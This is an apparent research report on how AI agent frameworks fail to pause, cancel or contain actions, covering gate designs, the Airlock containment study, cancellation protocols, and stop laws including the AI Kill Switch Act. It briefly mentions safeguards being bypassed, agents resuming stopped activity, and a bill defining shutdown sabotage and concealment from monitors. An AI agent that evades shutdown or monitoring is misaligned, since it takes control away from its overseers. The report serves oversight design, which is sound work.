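An action counts as having happened once the tool can't undo it by itself, for instance when it hands over an email for delivery. No framework formally guarantees all these requirements. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing "graph execution", meaning the whole workflow.

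The first failure involves two workflow branches that run in parallel. The times in this example and the next three are invented.

- 0.0 seconds: One branch prepares a $3,000 chair order that needs the manager's approval. Another starts an email accepting the supplier's offer.
- 0.1 seconds: The first branch pauses.
- 0.2 seconds: The second branch sends the email.
- 0.3 seconds: The manager sees the approval request.
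- 60 seconds: She rejects the order, but the supplier already has her acceptance.

In Khan's tests, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver the person's decision, so a faster answer wouldn't have stopped it.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with a single approval gate. LangGraph runs actions in rounds. During the pause, all 577 actions in the same round as the gate went ahead, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did the 363 actions after the gate on its own path. A developer can therefore protect an action by placing it behind the gate. The actions that ran during the pause had no gate of their own, so whether this is a fault depends on whether a pause should stop the whole workflow or only the branch with the gate.

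In the second failure, resuming the work repeats an action.

- 0 seconds: A workflow step pays a supplier a $200 deposit.
- 1 second: The same step asks the manager to approve the full order, and the framework pauses.
- 5 minutes: She approves.
- 5 minutes and 1 second: The framework restarts the step from the beginning and pays the deposit again.

LangGraph's documentation does mention that a step restarts from its beginning. Three of the other frameworks save completed work and don't repeat it.

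In the third failure, a cancelled action completes anyway.

- 0 seconds: An agent calls a payment tool that needs ten seconds.
- 3 seconds: The manager cancels the run, and the framework reports that it has been cancelled.
- 10 seconds: The tool completes the payment.

This happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the main program. Python could interrupt tools that regularly hand control back to the main program, but not tools on their own thread. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even tools that hand back control kept running. So whether the cancel button works can depend on how someone wrote the tool, which the manager can't see.

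The fourth failure has the same cause, but a deadline triggers it.

- 0 seconds: An agent starts an order with a five-second limit.
- 5 seconds: The software reports a timeout.
- 8 seconds: The order goes through.

If the agent takes the timeout to mean that the order failed and tries again, the manager gets two sets of chairs.

### Results by framework

| Framework and version | Acts during a pause | Repeats on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
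|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
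| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, on a separate thread | The timeout report came only after the action |

CrewAI asked for human feedback only after a tool had run, so it had no approval gate to bypass. When its time limit expired, the caller still had to wait for the action to finish before receiving the timeout error.

The timeout results for Python LangGraph and Microsoft's framework are weaker evidence against the frameworks themselves, because neither had its own time limit for a whole run and Khan used Python's general one instead. OpenAI's kit avoids the problem by not allowing its timeout to be attached to a tool that it couldn't interrupt.

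Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each completed step so that work can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat completed actions when it resumed, but a parallel action still went ahead during an approval pause. Khan doesn't count this as a violation, because Temporal doesn't guarantee that pausing one branch stops the others. A tool receives a cancellation when it reports back to Temporal, so cancellation worked for tools that did so regularly. A tool that didn't report back finished its action after the cancellation was visible to the caller.

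### How often models trigger the first failure

A framework may allow an action during a pause even if no model ever attempts one. To measure how often models do, Khan wrote ten tasks. Each had one consequential tool, such as a refund or a transfer, and two harmless lookup tools. A plan was vulnerable if it called the consequential tool and at least one lookup in the same turn.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each of the three tasks most likely to cause trouble 100 times per model. The percentages below are based only on runs in which the model called the consequential tool.

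| Model | Vulnerable plans, ten tasks | Live runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o made the vulnerable plan in 75 of 100 runs of one clean-up task, and Claude did so in 34 of 100 runs of a transfer task.

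Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 (18%) let an action through. Khan chose the tasks for their high rates, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. The action also went ahead every time a model made the vulnerable plan. That was almost certain to happen because the test workflow put the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request. If a developer had put the action behind the approval, only the harmless lookups should have run during the pause.

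It is more dangerous for a model to start two consequential actions together when only one of them waits for approval. Khan looked for this in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked up information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a change also included a lookup. But GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 batches that included a change, while Claude never did.

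Whether a model requests several actions at once may depend more on the task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each had two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks that need several changes are also common in τ-bench, where the benchmark's own solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Newer models may plan differently, though.

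### Public incidents and fixes

Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 incidents, reported by other people, in which a stop control had failed. Six involved repeated actions, five involved parallel approvals, and two involved work that continued after cancellation. In one of the last two, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out.

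The evidence is weakest for the failure Khan considers most serious, in which an action happens while somebody is still deciding on a pending request. The five reports on parallel approvals describe frameworks mishandling several pending requests, but none describes this failure. Khan suggests that operators may not notice it, or may blame the tool. The collection also comes mostly from LangGraph, which has the largest public tracker. Nobody knows how many runs went well, so the collection shows that people encounter some of these failures but not how often.

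By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had merged a partial fix for single approvals. They had also closed three bugs in January that affected how parallel approvals reach the right branch. A maintainer's report about several approvals within one step was still open as a proposed improvement.

Khan had also reported that a crash at the wrong moment could make LangGraph repeat a completed action. Several developers reproduced the fault on other machines, and maintainers or community members proposed three fixes.

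*Airlock* (2026), a study of containing failures in systems of agents, reports that a later version of CrewAI, 1.15.28, still had no stop or cancel command, and human review still came after the action. Developers could add their own check before each tool call, but some errors in that check would let the call through.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework has three options when branches run in parallel and an approval request pauses only its own branch. It can hold back every other action in that step, which gives up parallel work, let those actions go ahead, or require every action to get permission from a separate component just before it happens.

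Khan built such a component, SoundGate, and placed it outside the framework so that it doesn't depend on each framework's developers fixing their own code. Before a side effect, the tool sends SoundGate the name of the run, a label for the action, and whether it needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
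3. If someone has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the deposit example, the restarted step would try to pay "deposit for order 118" a second time, and the gate would block it. This depends on the label staying the same. If the tool generated a new label for each attempt, the gate would treat the second payment as new. If two different deposits shared a label, the gate would block the second one, which is inconvenient but easier to notice than a double payment.

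The gate would hold the supplier email only if the developer had marked emails as needing approval. It doesn't detect pauses in other branches, so under the fifth rule it would release an unmarked email immediately. It therefore solves the problem by requiring a separate approval for each risky action, rather than by stopping the whole workflow while one approval is pending.

Every side effect has to go through the gate, because the gate can block only the requests it receives. If a purchasing tool contacts suppliers directly, it will still place orders after the manager cancels the run at the gate. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate. A tool that somebody forgot to connect to the gate then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

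The gate also can't recall an action it has released, so it doesn't fully meet the fourth requirement. If the ten-second payment tool gets permission at the start and the manager cancels after three seconds, the payment still goes through at ten. If the tool instead prepares for nine seconds before requesting permission, the gate refuses. Developers should make tools request permission as late as possible.

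### What Khan proved and what it costs

Khan formally verified the gate's rules in a mathematical model of the gate, not in the whole running program. The rest of the evidence comes from tests and assumptions.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rules never release a rejected action, or release the same action twice | Formal proof for the model, for any number of runs and actions |
| The running program follows the model | 12 million random operations, with no disagreement |
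| Simultaneous requests don't break the rules | Exhaustive check of the model at small sizes, and of three small scenarios in the program |
| The gate blocks the failures Khan found in all six frameworks | Tests, with every side effect going through the gate |
| Every tool in a real system uses the gate | An assumption, which the operating system can partly enforce |

Random testing and formal checks exposed two errors in earlier versions. One allowed an action to be released a second time after a tool resubmitted it without the approval requirement. The proof doesn't cover the network code, the operating system, or a version that runs on several machines to keep working if one fails.

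In another test, GPT-4o handled the same 20 τ-bench shop conversations with and without the gate. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change and at most 3.3, while a typical conversation took about 37 seconds. The gate released all 20 changes it received because the test approved each one automatically, so these figures leave out the time a person would need to decide. In a separate speed test, saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash took a median of roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

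The two versions had different outcomes in eight of the 20 conversations, and the version without the gate did better in five of those eight. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. This is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect.

The code that connects a Python tool to the gate is 22 lines long, but finding every tool that needs it takes more work. The gate must also keep running, because tools are supposed to refuse to act when they can't reach it.

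### Cancellation between separate systems

A framework can try to stop tools running in its own program, but it can only send a cancel request to a tool or agent running on someone else's computer.

*Cancellation*, in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, recommends that a server stop work on a cancelled request and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. If a request times out, the client should cancel it and stop waiting, so a timeout doesn't guarantee that the server stops work either.

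The client may therefore receive no response whether or not the server stopped. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK, for example, a cancellation sends a signal that long-running tools are supposed to check, but doesn't force any tool to end. If a tool keeps running and returns a result after the cancellation, the SDK suppresses the result, so an order could go through without the agent that placed it receiving the receipt.

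For longer jobs, the Model Context Protocol has an extension called *Tasks*, which gives each job an identifier and a status that the client can look up. A server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task it has on record, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and end as "completed". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, which saves memory but discards the identifier needed to check the outcome.

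Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agents may come from different companies and have no access to each other's internal workings. *Airlock* reports that under version 1.0 an agent tries to cancel a task when asked, "but success is not guaranteed". The agent can also return an error if the task's state doesn't allow cancellation.

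A2A has no command to cancel all tasks at once. An operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, so she must know which agents to query.

Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the A2A cancel command, says that if the agent supports the command, the client should expect no more updates about the task. This is poor evidence that work has stopped, because an agent could keep working without sending updates.

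*Cancel task*, from the defence company Anduril's developer documentation, has a stricter rule about reporting. An agent that already has the task decides whether cancellation is possible. It must then either mark the task as ended or return a rejection with an explanation. The agent can still refuse, but the operator should find out.

### Why an accepted cancellation is not confirmation

An accepted cancellation shows that a server received the request. Confirming the outcome requires evidence about the work itself and about any side effects that happened before the work stopped.

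Suppose the finance manager cancels twelve orders of $300 each, and all twelve suppliers' servers acknowledge within a second. A minute later, nine tasks have the status "cancelled", two are "completed" and one is still "working". She has spent $600, and another $300 is uncertain, so she would have been wrong to conclude from the acknowledgements that she had $3,600 to spend elsewhere.

Even the nine cancelled tasks may need checking, because a task that ended before completion can already have had several effects. An ordering tool might reserve the goods, charge the card and then send a receipt. If the cancellation arrives after the charge, the task can end as "cancelled" even though the card was charged.

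A final status can also mislead in the other direction. In the test where Joshi's Crewroom harness reported a command as aborted while it kept running, Crewroom then exited with the code that normally signals success. Another program that read only this code could not have detected the attempt to stop the command.

The manager should therefore save the task identifiers and keep checking each task's status until it is final, even though the Tasks extension doesn't require this. She should then compare the results with the suppliers' order records and her bank account. With a gate like SoundGate, she could first cancel the run there to prevent new orders. She would then need to check only the orders the gate had already released, provided none of her tools could bypass it.

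## Finding which agents and actions a change must reach

A manager who cancels twelve orders knows which twelve tasks to check, but when one agent makes a mistake, she may not know which others have relied on it. Suppose a research agent in the purchasing system misreads a catalogue and reports that a $900 desk costs $90. Two purchasing agents have read the price, and one of them has used it in a budget that a third agent now follows. Even if every stop command works, stopping only the research agent leaves the other three working with the wrong figure. If she stops the whole system, she also loses the work of the agents buying monitors and printers, which never saw the price.

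*Airlock* measured both kinds of loss. In tests with the A2A standard, cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented them in all 42 runs but kept none of the sound work at risk. In LangGraph, rolling the workflow back to a point before the fault also prevented the harm, but the agents had to redo 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions outside the system.

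### Tracing who used what

The Airlock system runs agents in a tree of permissions. An agent that starts another can pass on only permissions that it holds itself, and an administrator can restrict the new agent further:

permissions of a subagent ⊆ (what the administrator allows it) ∩ (permissions of the agent that started it)

This limits what each agent can do, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still order desks at the wrong price. So software on each computer also logs the messages, files and results that agents receive. Airlock combines these logs into a record of which agent used which output.

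When an alert names a faulty output, the software follows this record forwards. It marks an agent as affected if the agent used the faulty output, or used another agent's output after that other agent was affected. For example, if agent A used agent B's list of chairs at 10:00 and agent B read the wrong desk price at 10:05, agent A isn't affected, because the list was still sound at 10:00.

The record tends to include too much. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used. It also treats later turns in the same conversation as affected, because the faulty information may still be in the agent's memory.

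### Quarantine or a narrower cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. The software pauses every affected agent, blocks its outgoing messages and actions, and holds the files it has produced and the actions it has scheduled. The other agents keep working.

Quarantine can also stop useful work, because an affected agent may have several jobs. An alternative, which the researchers call the optimized cut, separates the affected agents from the actions the operator wants to protect, using the set of restrictions estimated to prevent the least sound work. A restriction might pause an agent, withdraw one permission or hold a single message.

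For example, suppose three affected agents buy desks through the same supplier connection and also answer questions from staff. Pausing an agent carries a penalty of 5, withdrawing an agent's payment permission carries a penalty of 1, and blocking the connection carries a penalty of 2. Any of these methods would prevent the bad orders, but the total penalty would be 15 for pausing all three agents, 3 for withdrawing their permissions and 2 for blocking the connection. The software would therefore block the connection, leaving the agents free to answer questions.

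A restriction is useless if it arrives after the order has gone out, so the calculation counts it only if

time now + 0.05 seconds + expected control delay < earliest time of the harmful action

The default control delay is 0.4 seconds, so a restriction applies to an order due in 0.5 seconds but not to one due in 0.4.

Agents keep working during the calculation, and logs from different computers arrive at different times. Airlock therefore adds broader temporary holds when time is short. It releases them only after every computer involved has confirmed its restrictions and the controller has read that computer's log up to the confirmation. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, no affected agent can carry out a protected action after this point. Agents can still carry out harmful actions between the alert and the confirmation.

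### A wrong schedule in a smart home

The researchers tested the choice between these responses in a simulated household service with a real control system. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant answered users' questions and sometimes switched a desk lamp, while an automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work.

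In a typical run without intervention, the wrong entry had affected 15 of 81 tasks by then. The assistant had already sent 7 wrong lamp commands, and another 13 were still preventable. Cancelling queued commands would have helped little. In seven other workflows the researchers tested, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, because the rest belonged to work they had not yet done.

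The table shows the average number of commands and answers per run after the late alert.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the schedule | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty source | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
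| Optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the source prevented none of the 13 commands, because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. Stopping the team prevented all 13 but shut down the assistant. Full quarantine had the same result, so at this stage tracing gave no advantage over a team stop.

The optimized cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant kept replying, but none of its answers were correct. The researchers had classed replies as something the system didn't need to protect, so the software treated them as service worth keeping. Users would probably prefer no answer to one that is always wrong.

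When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, rejecting the source was the simplest response and worked best, keeping all 45 answers correct. Each Airlock method averaged only 9 because it blocked the first reading in one run out of five.

Neither method can remove the wrong schedule from the assistant's memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a repair that traces a faulty memory to later plans and actions, then replays only the affected steps that matter for the answer. The repair also depends on good records, because a missing link leaves some of the damage in place and a false link makes the agent discard sound work.

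Control commands were sometimes slower than Airlock's planning estimate. At the busiest computer, about one command in a hundred took at least 2.3 seconds. That was fast enough to stop the first preventable lamp command, which came 7.6 seconds after the alert, but a payment due within a second might have gone through. When the researchers added a four-second delay in another test, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, while the version that considered them let none through.

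### When the narrower cut is worth the trouble

A test with real language models gives stronger evidence for the optimized cut. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar that contained a wrong booking. In every run with the error, the model that read the booking accepted it. Both Airlock methods prevented every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alert. When the main planner had read the wrong booking, full quarantine left all six questions to the assistant unanswered, while the optimized cut let it answer five correctly, all but the one about the affected room.

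The two tests had different results because an agent exposed to an error can still do some of its work correctly. Whether an affected agent should keep talking depends on how much of its work relies on the faulty information, and the record of who read what doesn't show that.

In ordinary batch workflows, the optimized cut and quarantine both prevented all harmful actions after the alert in all 54 runs. The cut kept a median of 100% of the sound work at risk, compared with 83% for quarantine. But over 48 matched runs the average difference was only 4.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the cut needed about twice as many control messages. The cut had a clear advantage in a test where affected agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. It kept all the sound work, while quarantine kept 54%.

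A simpler method that picked restrictions one at a time by their cost also prevented all harm in the 54 runs and kept a median of 100%, so knowing which agents had used the bad output seems to matter more than calculating the perfect cut.

### What has to be true for tracing to work

Airlock's guarantee depends on three main assumptions: the alert identifies the true source, all messages and outside actions pass through Airlock's software, and the agents don't try to evade it.

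An alert may identify only a symptom, such as one bad order. In all 36 test runs with such alerts, tracing backwards ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Containing only the symptom was often enough, but it failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the source had fed several branches.

An agent that contacts a supplier outside the system leaves no entry in the record. Work can also continue after the agents that began it have stopped. *Airlock* recounts a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which stopping the current runs did not end the activity, because newly started agents resumed it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains how a task can keep its authority after its local process ends, through remote subtasks, queued jobs, scheduled jobs and credentials passed to other agents. It proposes certifying that a task's authority has ended only after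 the system has accounted for everything that depended on that authority. For the purchasing system, this would include an order scheduled for next week as well as the agents running today.

The record also has to arrive in time. With 63 agents, logs typically reached Airlock's controller between 27 and 91 seconds late, depending on the run. Harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. The software correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment, but that didn't stop the actions. The researchers put their current controller's limit at roughly ten agents on three computers.

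Language models make precise tracing difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that they paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, and may reuse it in a later session. Searching for copied text would miss this influence, but treating everything an agent has read as an influence flags too much. When Airlock monitored three coding agents revising a document, it marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as affected because of three readings of an outdated version. Agents that read the faulty text to repair it also triggered new rounds of containment.

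### Tracing a change of plan

A changed goal is harder to trace than a faulty output. If the manager marked her original goal as faulty, Airlock would find that every agent had used it, and quarantine would stop them all. To keep some of their work, the system needs information about why the agents made each decision.

*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) proposes recording these reasons in a graph. Its entries include facts, assumptions, constraints, objections and decisions, and its links show which entries depend on which. In the paper's example, specialist agents have planned a product launch when the person in charge cuts its budget from 100 million to 40 million. The cut rules out a strategy based on paid advertising. A plan to work with regional partners remains valid because it has its own justification, and the legal conclusions also remain valid. Only the specialists whose work has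 changed need to start again.

A conclusion can have several independent sets of reasons. It survives if at least one set is complete:

supported = (every reason in set 1 holds) or (every reason in set 2 holds) or ...

Suppose an agent had two sets of reasons for choosing a supplier, either of which was enough. The first was that the supplier was cheapest. The second was that the office needed delivery by Friday and only this supplier could manage it. If the manager drops the deadline, the second set fails, but the price still supports the choice, so the software keeps the decision and marks it as weakened. If the supplier also raises its price above its competitors', neither set holds and an agent must reconsider.

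The software follows links from the changed entry and stops wherever a conclusion's status and reasons stay the same. Manivannan tested this on 600 generated graphs, and the software found exactly the affected entries every time while inspecting an average of 15% of all entries. Reopening everything downstream of the change required inspecting 60%, and on average only about a tenth of the entries marked this way had changed.

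The perfect score shows that the algorithm works when the graph is complete, but the graph is unlikely to be complete if language models have to supply the links. Accuracy fell quickly when Manivannan deleted links at random and switched off the safeguard that restarts the whole process.

| Links deleted | Affected entries found | Cases with exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
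| 5% | 96% | 81% |
| 10% | 91% | 60% |
| 30% | 75% | 24% |

A pilot with language-model agents found another problem. It used 12 invented company decisions and gave the software the correct graph for each. Reopening only the affected parts produced a valid new decision in six cases. In the other six, the system declined to decide because the agent writing the decision had not received enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria. Repeating the whole structured discussion produced a valid decision in all 12. Manivannan has since proposed passing on the missing context but has not tested this.

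The savings were also modest. The selective method still reworked 62% of the entries and started specialists only 11% less often. A program made the changes in a fixed format, so the pilot doesn't show whether the system would correctly interpret a change that a person described in their own words.

BoardroomAI requires a full restart when the overall objective changes. It could therefore help the purchasing manager when she cuts the budget, but not when she switches from equipping an office to equipping home workers. A new objective means that every decision has to be reconsidered, while limits affect some decisions more than others.

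### What to do with work already under way

After the system identifies what a change affects, it still has to select how to handle work at different stages. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that handles finished, running and planned tasks differently.

| State of the task | If the change affects it | If the records show it is unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Redo it if still needed | Reuse the result |
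| Running | Cancel it, then redo it if still needed | Let it continue |
| Not started | Don't start the old version | Start it as planned |

The software records which information each task reads so that it can find the tasks a change affects. A budget cut affects a task that read the budget, but not one that read only the delivery address. The software checks again before it accepts a result, because a running task may read changed information just before it finishes. If the records are incomplete, the software redoes more of the work, and if necessary starts over.

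In tests on two agent applications, REVISE used 41% and 56% fewer model calls than a full restart. But in all 48 test cases without detailed records, it did the equivalent of a full restart. In one application, its median completion time was also only 6% shorter than that of a simpler method that redid everything after the first conflict.

Qi and colleagues also examined 5,825 real sessions with coding agents. In 118 (2%), they could see the agent working while a later message from the user waited in the queue. The agent's replies typically overlapped with the waiting message for 5.5 seconds, but one in twenty overlapped for about 57 seconds or more, and the longest overlap was 14 minutes. They read 30 of these cases closely and judged 20 to be real changes to the task. In six of the 20, part of the work seemed independent of the change. They chose the 30 cases for variety, so they can't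 be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Deciding what to keep takes time, so it makes sense to block the old work first. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this order in the software that runs the language model itself. The software first withdraws the old run's permission to publish results, then works out which completed computation the new run can reuse.

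### Actions that can't be taken back

By the time a goal changes, some actions have already affected the world outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by how far an agent can undo them. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and an agent can delete a file it created. It can cancel a booking for a fee, but it may be unable to recover a settled payment. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new goal, no model or planning method can fully satisfy that goal.

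One proposed method goes back to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that can't be exactly undone. In tests with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

The rule can still discard too much. Suppose the agents order chairs, then a conference table, then monitors, then keyboards, before the manager changes the goal to equipping home workers. Only the table conflicts with the new goal, but going back to the point before it was ordered also cancels the monitors and keyboards, which home workers need. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rollback point is optimal under their assumptions, but they don't consider keeping some later actions and undoing others. With complete records, REVISE could keep the monitor and keyboard orders.

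### Choosing where to step in

These methods assume that the person already knows what to change. But she may only see that the work is going wrong, and then she has to find the decision that caused the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists this among the unsolved problems in training teams of agents. Zhang credits Anthropic with the idea of mid-trace steerability, a person's ability to inspect a partly completed run, intervene at a particular point and have the change carry through sensibly. The person needs to know which earlier decision caused the problem and which later decisions would no longer hold if it were changed. If they change the wrong one, the system may return to its old course, or subagents may continue on outdated assumptions. Zhang found that none of the 84 works in the survey trained agents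 to support this ability.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a more manual tool, AGDebugger, which lets a user return a team of agents to an earlier point, edit a message and see what happens differently. In the desk example, the manager could go back to the research agent's report, correct $90 to $900 and let the team continue. She would still have to find that report among the agents' messages and cancel any desks the team had already ordered.

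## Laws and proposals on stopping AI systems

The manager in the purchasing example can stop her agents because they work for her. A government that wants to stop another company's agents needs legal authority to give the order, and somebody at the company needs the technical means to carry it out.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, guidelines and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

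Perez, a law professor, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. Lawmakers also have to decide who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. This is harder with a team of agents because several organisations each control part of it. If the purchasing agents went wrong, the model's developer could cut off access to the model, the manager's company could withdraw the agents' payment permissions, and a cloud provider could shut down the computers running the agents. None of them could recall an order that a supplier had already shipped.

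### Stop provisions in Europe and Korea

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build this ability into the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must ensure that someone oversees it, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks.

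These high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

The Act does not define "safe state". Suppose five agents sort 500 job applications, and the personnel manager presses stop after they have wrongly rejected 300 people by email. The agents are idle, but 300 people believe they have lost the job and 200 have heard nothing. It is unclear whether that counts as safe, or whether the stop procedure should also hold back unsent emails and flag the mistaken rejections. The provision refers to the system, so a button that stopped only the agent sending emails would arguably not comply if the other four carried on. Perez adds that the Act does not specify who may order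 a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

Article 60 of Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2020) provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez notes that it operates only when a government agency requests it, so an engineer or user who notices the danger first would have to persuade an agency to act. Korea also has a newer, separate AI Basic Act. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives its starting date as 22 January 2026 and describes general duties on safety, transparency and user protection.

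### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

No American law written specifically for AI lets the government halt a running system, according to Perez. When officials wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they used export controls.

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon had shown officials how its researchers got around some of the safeguards.

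The order required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone, although the order allowed US citizens to keep using them.

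Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, recorded when the withdrawal took effect for him. His script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped replying.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its findings with officials |
| 12 June, 1:00pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
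| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 12 June, 9:58pm | Fable 5 still answers Willison |
| 12 June, 9:59pm | Willison gets an error message recommending an older model |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

For Willison, the shutdown took effect 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order. This doesn't show how long the technical shutdown took, because Anthropic was also arguing its case to officials after they announced the export rules, according to Axios. Restoration took much longer. When Anthropic announced it, the company was still working to bring Fable 5 back on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026)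 called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The two sides still disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the threat, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

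The order had a broader effect than its wording called for because it depended on a fact the company couldn't check. The purchasing manager could cause the same problem by banning suppliers under investigation. If her agents have no list of investigations, they must either risk breaking the ban or stop buying altogether. A list of banned suppliers would let them keep buying from the others. Similarly, the government could have restricted specific accounts or given Anthropic time to build a nationality check, though the delay would have let foreign users keep their access in the meantime.

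### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 to give the government a power designed for such cases. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Congress had not enacted the bill by early October. The provisions described here are from the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

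The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would cover companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. The purchasing manager's company would not have this duty because it only buys access to a model.

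The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after consulting two other officials and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last three don't require any actual harm, so the power is wider than the sponsors' talk of "catastrophic harm" suggests.

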